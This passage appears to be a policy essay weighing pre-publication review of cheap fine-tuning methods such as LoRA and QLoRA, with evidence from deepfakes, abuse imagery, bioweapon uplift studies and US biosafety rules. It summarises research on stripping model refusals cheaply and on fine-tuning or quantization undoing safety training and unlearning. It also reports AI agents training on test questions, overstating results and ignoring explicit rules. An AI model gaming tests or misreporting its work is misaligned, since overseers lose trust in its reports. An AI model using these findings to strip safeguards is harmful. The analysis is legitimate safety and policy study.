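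A rule that anyone can evade can't do much to concentrate power, so the critics' two complaints are consistent only if law-abiding people obey the rule and criminals don't. That is plausible for methods, since a university would submit its paper for review while an anonymous programmer would upload code without asking. But everyone could then use that code, so power wouldn't become much more concentrated unless the rule also banned using it.

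Howard trusts most people to mean well and use AI to protect each other. Good intentions may not be enough where attack is much easier than defence. In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic gives biology as a possible example, as do the treaty's drafters. Howard would deal with such threats by securing dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers. He also accepts that some connections between AI and sensitive infrastructure should require safety checks in advance.

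Both essays attack licensing, in which an official body decides who may build a model. A written assessment of a method is much milder. Howard supports rules that make people disclose information about AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that open-source AI needs guardrails, and in later work for the Knight First Amendment Institute they argue for spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint. A review that could block publication would be another chokepoint, but a review that only gave defenders early warning would suit their approach quite well.

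### Scrutiny from outside

Chan and colleagues, who think cheap fine-tuning is hazardous, acknowledge a strong consensus in software engineering and cryptography that openness is the best guarantee of security. Outsiders find flaws that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this outside scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, and adds that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights.

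Some of this scrutiny involves fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models and found that filtering was a weaker safeguard than it had seemed. If researchers needed permission to publish such methods, developers might go on trusting safeguards that don't work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting access to models may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

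The comparison with ordinary software doesn't hold for repairs. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its maker sends out a fix and most users install it. Nobody can do the same for released weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes are impossible to recall. And a method that only saves memory hasn't exposed a flaw that anyone could fix.

Reviewing a method also doesn't have to mean keeping it secret. If a review delays release by two months, outsiders can still examine the method just as thoroughly afterward, although they can't use it to study anything else in the meantime.

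### What people use cheap fine-tuning for

Chan and colleagues include minority-language versions and academic research in their list of benefits. Their academic example is the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers had to fine-tune models to investigate it.

Private use is probably the hardest of these benefits to get any other way. Someone with confidential files may not want to send them to a rented computer, so they need a method that works on hardware they own. Most attackers can rent a chip instead. The 300-million-token attack on filtered models costs less than $20 that way, while a phone that handled 3 million tokens a night would need 100 nights to run it. Private fine-tuning does also help attackers who would rather not leave records with a cloud company.

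Opponents of review also argue that safety research depends on cheap fine-tuning, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues is a useful test of that claim. AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

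Low-rank adapters were among the permitted techniques, and both the humans' and the agents' best methods against deception trained them. But the agents could have done without adapters, because full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 84 GB at 12 bytes per parameter, and an H200 has 141 GB. Saving memory mattered more in a larger experiment, in which twelve agents with eight H100s each spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning of that model would take 864 GB, and eight H100s have 640 GB in total, so the agents probably used adapters or some other way to save memory.

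This is an example of safety research that benefits from cheap fine-tuning, but two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, which could have paid for more hardware. Poorer groups depend more on such methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for leading open-weight models, which leaves more of that work to universities and non-profits.

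Researchers also gain more than attackers when each run is cheaper. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for each kind of behaviour, so any saving per run was multiplied about 150 times. An attacker who copies a published recipe may need only one or two runs.

### Review without a veto

People would lose these benefits only if a review stopped a method or delayed it for a long time. A review could have a milder result, such as partial release, which Hagendorff's scale of openness already allows for. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also quotes an earlier conclusion by Whittlestone and Ovadya that the risks depend on timing and distribution as well as content.

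A reviewer of QLoRA, for instance, could have approved both the paper and the library, and asked only that the team tell developers of open-weight models about the method a few weeks before release. This would not have harmed any minority-language project, and it would have let the developers include QLoRA in worst-case fine-tuning tests of their next models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of assessment.

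Opponents reasonably answer that a review this mild wouldn't prevent much. Early notice doesn't help with models already released, and another group might publish the same idea in the meantime. A review that could block release could prevent more harm, but it would put the benefits at risk, and some researchers might drop a project rather than submit it. Even a short delay is hard to justify for a general method, because its benefits are broad and its harm is hard to assess. A tool built to defeat safeguards has fewer legitimate users, so delaying or restricting it does less harm.

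### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) mostly defends open-weight models, but it also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Hugging Face and Unsloth, whose libraries make fine-tuning cheap. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls the support for distillation the one surprising part of the letter.

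Anthropic did not sign. It denied in a statement that it wanted to ban open-weight models, but called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models and an end to "industrial-scale distillation". Masnick (2026) objects in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wants to ban everything that makes those models good.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia backed the letter, and Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase its chip sales. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, though OpenAI later signed the letter.

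The two sides are closer on methods than their argument suggests. The signatories accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and Anthropic's demand is about distillation on an industrial scale. Neither side proposes reviewing papers on distillation before publication. A rule against copying a competitor's model without permission would punish a company for how it uses the technique, as Howard recommends, without requiring anyone to predict how others might use it.

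## How much a cheaper method adds to the harm

If Hu and colleagues had never published LoRA, some of the people who have misused it would have found another way to do the same thing, and others would have given up. A method's marginal risk is only the harm that would not have happened without it:

D = H₁ − H₀

Here H₁ is the harm people do when the method is public, and H₀ is the harm they would do if it stayed private and nothing else changed. H₀ is rarely zero, because someone without the new method can use an older one, rent a bigger computer, download a model someone has already altered, or try to misuse a company's hosted model.

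Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar comparison for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor works out what harm people could already do and how well existing defences protect against it, then looks for evidence of how much harm the release adds. The same steps work for a method, but nobody can observe H₀, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether misuse rose when the method appeared.

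The size of D matters for every position except the treaty's, whose supporters worry about a different harm. Assessing methods makes sense only if D is large for at least some of them. Those who would assess only models expect most of the harm to depend on which models are available. Those who oppose all review expect D to be small or impossible to prevent.

### Deepfakes

The best evidence comes from models that generate images from text. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted deepfake variants, which are image models fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They first collected data on every model that creators had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 on Civitai, a website for sharing image models.

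| "Celebrity" models on Civitai | Count |
|---|---|
| Models | 34,439 |
| Downloads | 14,908,183 |
| Models tagged as LoRA | 27,549 (80%) |
| Users who had uploaded at least one | 2,804 |
| New models in December 2024 | almost 2,400 |

They then labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were deepfake variants, and 96% of those depicted women. Finally, the team read the two sites' rules and looked at how easily someone could make such a model. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many sexual images people had made. But many creators hinted at sexual use in their tags and descriptions, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

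Making a deepfake variant takes few pictures and little computing. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one online tutorial advertised that training takes 15 minutes on a card with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not test these claims. They describe the hardware as a consumer-grade laptop, which slightly understates it, since 24 GB is what a high-end desktop card has.

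Some researchers think efficient fine-tuning is the main reason for the rise in deepfake models, and cite as evidence that 80% of these models were made with LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method. That figure shows only that most makers chose LoRA, and it would be the same if all of them had been willing to use a slower method.

The timing suggests that the model mattered at least as much as LoRA. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. LoRA was three years old by then and had not changed, but Flux produced better pictures than earlier open models and was designed in a way that also made it cheap to customise with adapters. In December 2024, 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were for making deepfakes.

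When harm needs both a good model and a cheap method, the two marginal risks overlap. Suppose people would make 1,000 deepfake variants a month if they had both a new model and adapters, 300 if they had adapters but only the old model, and 100 if they had the new model but no adapters. Keeping the adapters private would then prevent 900 variants a month, and keeping the new model private would prevent 700. These add up to more than 1,000 because either step would prevent many of the same variants. People who want to assess methods and people who want to assess models can therefore both be right that their reform would have prevented most of the harm.

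A modest cost would probably deter the people who made these variants. Civitai users can tip creators, and all the deepfake models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Half of the uploaders had shared only one model. The most active had uploaded 975, which would take ten days of continuous computing at 15 minutes each, or more than three months with a method ten times slower.

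Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average, so most users only used models that others had fine-tuned. LoRA is useful to them because its adapters are small files that they can easily store, send and swap, which they could not do with full copies of a large model.

LoRA probably adds a lot of harm here, though nobody can quantify it. The counts may be too high, because some models may appear on both sites and some tags may be wrong. But they also leave out people who keep their models private, including those with the worst intentions. Civitai later changed its policy, announcing in May 2025 that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

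### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal authority to search for child sexual abuse material online and have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes LoRA as "driving the rapid proliferation" of AI-generated abuse material. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on one dark-web forum. Some depicted real children whom the analysts already knew to be victims. One such survivor is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters on images of her abuse and given the adapters away.

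The charity stresses that adapter files are small and work offline, which also matters on Civitai. Once offenders have copies, removing the original from a website achieves little. Much of the trade also happens in private, where analysts cannot see it.

The Internet Watch Foundation's figures depend on more than the use of adapters, though. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders had LoRA in both years, so the switch to video probably came from better video models. The figures include only material that analysts found and could identify as AI-generated, and analysts are likely to miss more of it as it becomes more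 realistic.

The Internet Watch Foundation also reports that some newer models can do, without additional training, what offenders used to need LoRAs for. LoRA's marginal risk in this area may therefore be falling. A method that adds a great deal of harm when it appears can add much less a few years later, because better models have made it unnecessary. An assessment based on 2023 figures would then overstate the harm a new adapter adds.

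### Renting as a substitute

Deepfake makers can do all their work on one consumer graphics card. Large language models need more memory, and renting more is an obvious alternative to using a memory-saving method. The table compares the three ways of fine-tuning from the first section, using H100s with 80 GB each at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The rent covers a full day, the time the best QLoRA chatbot of 2023 took to fine-tune on a single, slower card.

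| Method | H100s needed for 65 billion parameters | Rent for 24 hours | Largest model on one 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10 | $480 | 2 billion parameters |
| LoRA | 2 | $96 | 11 billion |
| QLoRA | 1 | $48 | 34 billion |

These estimates leave out the memory needed for intermediate results, so real jobs need slightly more. They also overstate the cost of the larger set-ups, since ten cards finish sooner than one. Even so, someone who could rent hardware but had no access to QLoRA would pay at most about $48 more per day, which would not deter a serious attacker.

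The last column shows the saving for someone who will use only their own machine. Some offenders insist on using their own. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen them advise one another against cloud-based models because they fear surveillance. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such models for abuse material. These offenders would presumably be just as wary of renting a chip.

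Other attackers seem less careful. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. These people used a company's servers, where staff could catch them, when they could have downloaded an open-weight model. They may not have thought about it, or they may have cared more about using the strongest model than about privacy. Making it cheaper to fine-tune a weaker model would do little to help people who want the strongest one.

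Memory-saving methods therefore add most to the harm when offenders need secrecy and an ordinary graphics card is enough. Abuse imagery fits both conditions.

Removing a language model's refusals already costs very little. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 on one graphics card. By 2026, people were sharing free tools for doing this, as well as already altered models. A new adapter that halved the 2023 cost would save an attacker less than $100, and nothing if the attacker downloads an altered model.

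### What limits serious misuse

Making a deepfake requires pictures that are often already on social media and skills that a tutorial can teach. Once cheap fine-tuning had removed the cost of computing as an obstacle, few others remained. Building a biological weapon is much harder, and computing is a small part of the difficulty.

Uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with one and people who attempt it without one. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan biological attacks on paper, and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with language models and those of teams with only the internet. The research group Active Site later ran a randomised trial in a laboratory, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Novices with language models completed the full set of tasks no more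 often than those with only the internet, though they did slightly better on most individual tasks.

Both results are old for this field, and neither study fine-tuned its models for the task. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested later models and found that they did better on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in the same month that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

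Cheap computing does not remove a model's weakness at long tasks like this. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, a memory-saving method would not have added much to its budget, and the model stayed below the company's threshold. The text needed to teach a filtered model about biological threats is also much harder to get than the $20 of computing needed to process it.

As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker needs computing power, data and skill, and the chances of getting each are independent. If a cheap method raises the chance of getting the computing power from 50% to 100%, it doubles the chance of getting all three, whatever the chances of getting the data and skill.

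| | Data | Skill | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a classmate | 90% | 90% | 40.5% | 81% |
| Biological weapon | 5% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The method doubles both risks. For the weapon, the increase is only 0.05 percentage points, but if an attack would kill a million people, that is 500 more expected deaths for every group that tries. Supporters of reviewing methods can fairly say that a small increase in the odds is worth preventing when the harm is this large.

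The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that 50% of the groups that want to build a weapon can't get the computing to fine-tune a model. That is hard to believe when the computing costs between $20 and a few hundred dollars. If 99% can already get it, the cheaper method raises the chance of success from 0.099% to 0.1%, and the estimate falls from 500 expected deaths to 10. That still matters, but the same effort would do more good if it went into keeping the data or the laboratory materials out of reach.

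Computing could limit attackers again if models become good enough to replace most of the skill attackers need, and the remaining step is an expensive round of training on a very large model. Reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 took 64 data-centre chips, more than a small group could easily rent without attracting attention. A method that brought such a job down to one desktop machine would add far more to the harm than QLoRA did, and would be a better candidate for review.

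### Harm that nobody intended

Cheap fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user intends no harm and only wants, for example, a better customer-service assistant.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on a common dataset of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less safe when they fine-tuned it through the company's paid service. Since the problem affects closed models too, techniques that make models cheap to modify do not cause it, but they greatly increase the number of people who can run into it.

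Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers can also make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents studied this effect and found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not cause the same broad misbehavior. Human experts rejected the agents' paper but thought this result was potentially interesting. If it holds up, giving a model a rude tone is less risky than training it on bad advice.

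Quantization can also undo unlearning, another safeguard, which developers use to suppress particular knowledge in a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had undergone unlearning in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten, compared with 83% in 4-bit form. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding the weights can erase such small changes. Someone who quantizes a model just to fit it on a laptop may therefore unknowingly restore knowledge that the developer had tried to remove.

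Marginal risk must be estimated differently when the user does not want the harm. An attacker whose tool stops working will look for another, but a small business that learns its assistant has become unsafe will usually want to fix it. The total unintended harm depends on how many people fine-tune models, how often this weakens a safeguard, and how often that leads to someone being hurt. A cheaper method increases the number of people who fine-tune, while better software could reduce how often doing so weakens safeguards.

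Library maintainers could do a fair amount about this. A library could give a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and report how its responses changed. It could also mix some examples of refusals into the training data unless the user opted out. Qi and colleagues found that this helped but did not fully restore safety. When someone quantized a model that had undergone unlearning, the library could tell them to repeat the developer's tests on the quantized version. For this to work, developers would have to publish those tests, or at least record in the model's files that they had used unlearning.

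Defaults are likely to work better than warnings. Beginners mostly copy published recipes, so whatever a recipe does automatically will happen in thousands of projects. A warning helps only if people read it. Some creators of deepfake variants on Civitai did ask users not to generate or publish sexual images, but Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that the creators had done anything to prevent it. AI agents now do some fine-tuning, and they may not follow warnings any more reliably than people do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored several explicit rules in their instructions, including a page limit.

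These defaults won't stop a criminal, who will switch them off. But they inconvenience ordinary users very little, a maintainer can add them to the next version without anyone's permission, and nobody has to delay publishing a method. There is therefore a stronger case for asking a library's makers about accidental harm than for asking them to predict crime, even though most accidents are less serious than crimes.

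### Whether holding a method back would delay anyone

A review that can withhold a method does good only if people go without the method for long enough to matter. LoRA is a discouraging example. Hu and colleagues posted their paper in June 2021, and the first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, the month the site launched. A one-year delay to LoRA would have ended five months before that upload. Stable Diffusion did not exist in June 2021, so a reviewer could hardly have foreseen this use.

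Delaying a successor to LoRA today would have a quicker effect, because the misuse is already happening, but a smaller one, because offenders would keep using LoRA. The delay would last until somebody else supplied what was missing, which might be working code for a method whose paper is public or the idea itself. Two experiments from 2026 give some indication of how well AI agents could supply either.

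#### Replacing the code

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one question per agent. One was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and an additional budget for graphics cards. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

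The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed people only for practical matters, such as help with one software bug, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite unreadable prose. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The agents started with reasonable ideas, often similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and continued. A second run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed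 in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. This could explain a harsh score, but it probably doesn't explain why both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and failed the agents' own reviews every time.

When a method's paper is public but its code is not, the finding about engineering matters most. Making QLoRA work with FSDP in early 2024 was this kind of engineering, and it took specialists. If agents can now do most such work in days, withholding a library would delay others much less than it would have then.

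#### Replacing the idea

The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that would improve on a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

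GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% if we ignore that its technique slowed training. It also seems to have relied on older methods instead of inventing one. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were.

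A developer who withheld an idea like SDPO would therefore have little to fear from these agents. Anyone using them would also need enough expertise to notice that the reported success was false. At $2 an hour, the GPU time alone would cost $6,000 per attempt, far more than a criminal could expect to save with a cheaper adapter. Criminals would keep using the older method until another honest researcher published the new one.

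The two experiments suggest that code is easier to replace than an idea, but Owen and Bye also report results that complicate this. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered its details. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. In another trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and Fable 5 also scored below the original.

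So agents can know an idea and still fail to make it work properly. The engineering that Kirgis and colleagues saw was mostly running experiments with existing tools. Getting a new training technique to work as well as it did for its inventors is harder, because small choices can spoil the result without causing any visible error. Publishing a paper without its code, a compromise included in Hagendorff's scale of openness, might therefore still delay the reproduction of a delicate method. The delay would probably be shorter for a method like LoRA, which takes only a few lines of mathematics to describe.

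#### Methods that save memory are easier to check

SDPO makes a model perform better, while most enabling techniques make it cheaper to run or train. This difference probably shortens any delay, because a programmer or an agent can tell within minutes whether a change to the software has reduced memory use, and then try another. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) gives efficiency as an example of work where success is easy to check. They write that progress there has been rapid and that companies already use agents for it. Both are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

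Agents are also getting better at fine-tuning models. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve small language models by training them further. Without this training, the models averaged 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% a few months later, and the best agent had reached 23.2% by March 2026. The human teams that had built the models got 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, so the scores need checking, but the gap with human teams was closing quickly.

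According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from the end of November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and judge the results. The overall pace has still increased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If research on efficiency has sped up as much, an idea that would once have taken other researchers a year to find would now take them four to nine months.

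That delay is too short to stop people from misusing a memory-saving method, but it would give developers time to test their next models against the method. Withholding an unusual idea could cause a longer delay if few people are looking for it and it is hard to get working. Withholding would matter most if the idea made models more capable as well as cheaper to train, since an attacker could not get the same result by renting more hardware.

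## What dual-use research rules in biology show

Supporters of reviewing AI methods often cite biology, where American officials have spent more than twenty years building a system of advance review. Its record gives some idea of whether reviewers can foresee misuse or withhold anything for long.

### The Fink Report and the bird-flu papers

In 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report. It listed seven "experiments of concern" that scientists should discuss with informed colleagues before starting, or at least before publishing in full. These experiments would defeat a vaccine, make a germ resist drugs, make it deadlier, help it spread, change which species it infects, hide it from tests or turn it into a weapon.

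The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise researchers and journals but not forbid anything. In 2007 the board produced the seven criteria that Grinbaum and Adomaitis later adapted to language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis trace the current debate to a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers gave historical curiosity as a motive, and added only in a late revision, after they had reconstructed the virus, that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health.

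The board faced a harder case in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, and in January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments. In March, after both teams had revised their papers, the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were published by June.

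Hagendorff's scale of openness allows for compromises such as publishing without the methods. That compromise failed here partly because officials couldn't find a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. The board had also started late. Both teams had finished their experiments, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference months earlier.

In the same month as the board's reversal, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular reviews of federally funded work on fifteen dangerous agents and toxins. This moved the main check to an earlier stage, since a funder can see a project before it begins and a journal sees it only when it is finished.

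### A pause and a handful of reviews

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a germ new abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, halted about twenty projects and later exempted about half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework requiring a departmental committee to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

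By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. Two came from the laboratories behind the 2012 bird-flu papers, and both got approval. The small number could mean that scientists seldom propose such experiments, or that funders seldom refer them for review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave some reason to suspect the second explanation. It found in January 2023 that the framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen but gave funders no standard for interpreting those words.

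A separate audit that month showed how much the system relied on researchers' reports. The health department's inspector general found that NIH had failed to follow up on a progress report about coronavirus research that EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research group, submitted nearly two years late.

In 2022 Boston University scientists combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus without first asking NIH. The university said that federal money had paid for tools and methods the scientists used, but not for the experiment itself. NIH's rules applied to the particular experiments it funded, so a method developed with public funds could later be used in work that NIH never saw.

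*Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, an article written while the White House was reviewing the 2012 and 2017 policies, found "substantial gaps" in both. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping rules, some binding and some advisory. None of this shows that the reviews prevented an accident or an attack, though a successful review would leave little trace. Few projects reached the highest level of review, and reviewers approved most of those that did.

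### How a review works

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier rules and described the procedure in detail. It divided risky research into two categories. An experiment fell into Category 1 if it met all three of these conditions:

- it used a listed agent or toxin
- experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence, resistance to treatment or a change in the species infected
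- someone could misuse the results to do serious harm "with no, or only minor, modification".

Category 2 covered work that could produce a more dangerous pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic.

The scientist in charge made the first judgement. If the funding agency then wanted to support the project, a committee at the scientist's university checked that judgement, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The agency decided on Category 1 experiments itself. Category 2 experiments also went to a panel from the agency's parent department. In either category, the experiment could not start until the agency approved the plan. A scientist who got a worrying result midway had to stop and report it.

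The 2024 policy also addressed the auditors' complaint by defining "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met the definition if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The definition gave no number, so experts could easily disagree about whether a 1% chance was trivial.

A small chance of disaster can also matter a great deal. If a new virus would kill a million people, a 1% chance of creating and releasing it means 10,000 expected deaths. A 0.1% chance, which many scientists would call highly unlikely, still means 1,000. A rule that ignores every unlikely outcome will therefore miss some of the worst risks, though extending it to every credible outcome would cover much of ordinary microbiology.

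### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's definition, as reproduced by the University of Maine, covered research that could cause disease by making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH told everyone it funded to check their projects for such work.

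*美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article from the Chinese magazine Science & Technology Review reposted on Huxiu, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics thought the suspensions were blocking useful, low-risk research. Some of the suspended projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

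The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the older policy in July 2026. It drops the list of agents and bans federal funding for a class of experiments that would have been reviewed under the older policy.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Listed agents and potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent or toxin |
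| Outcomes that trigger it | Nine in Category 1, four in Category 2 | Seven, if serious harm to society could follow |
| Effect | Funding possible if the benefits justify the risks | No funding for dangerous work; outside review of borderline work |
| Who advises or decides | Funding agency, with a departmental panel for Category 2 | Funding agency, advised by one government-wide body |
| Purely computational research | Voluntary guidance | Allowed, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" |

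The seven outcomes are almost word for word the board's 2007 criteria. Those criteria identified research that deserved a closer look, but now they help define what the government won't fund. The new wording is also broader. The 2007 list covered disrupting immunity "without clinical and/or agricultural justification". The new list drops that exception, although a footnote allows reviewers to weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures.

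Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. For borderline work, a university committee of at least five experts helps write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it can't produce a banned outcome, and can also include tighter cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory and handles materials, and advance notice to journals. The government-wide body should reply within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no concern.

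A funder can withdraw money from a project that violates the policy and bar the scientist or the whole institution from federal life-science funds for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. It only asks journals to "consider" setting up their own procedures for publication.

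Critics of the new policy include people who wanted stricter rules. Huxiu quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter regulation but thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would prefer the government to invest in safe laboratories and training.

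The new body was due by 18 October 2026 and detailed guidance for universities by 17 November, but neither appears to have been announced by early December. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until the agency had its own rules in place. Some affected scientists have therefore waited well over a year to learn whether they can continue.

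### Recombinant DNA, PCR and CRISPR

Nearly all of these rules concern particular germs or results. LoRA and QLoRA are more like biology's general-purpose techniques, which governments have treated quite differently.

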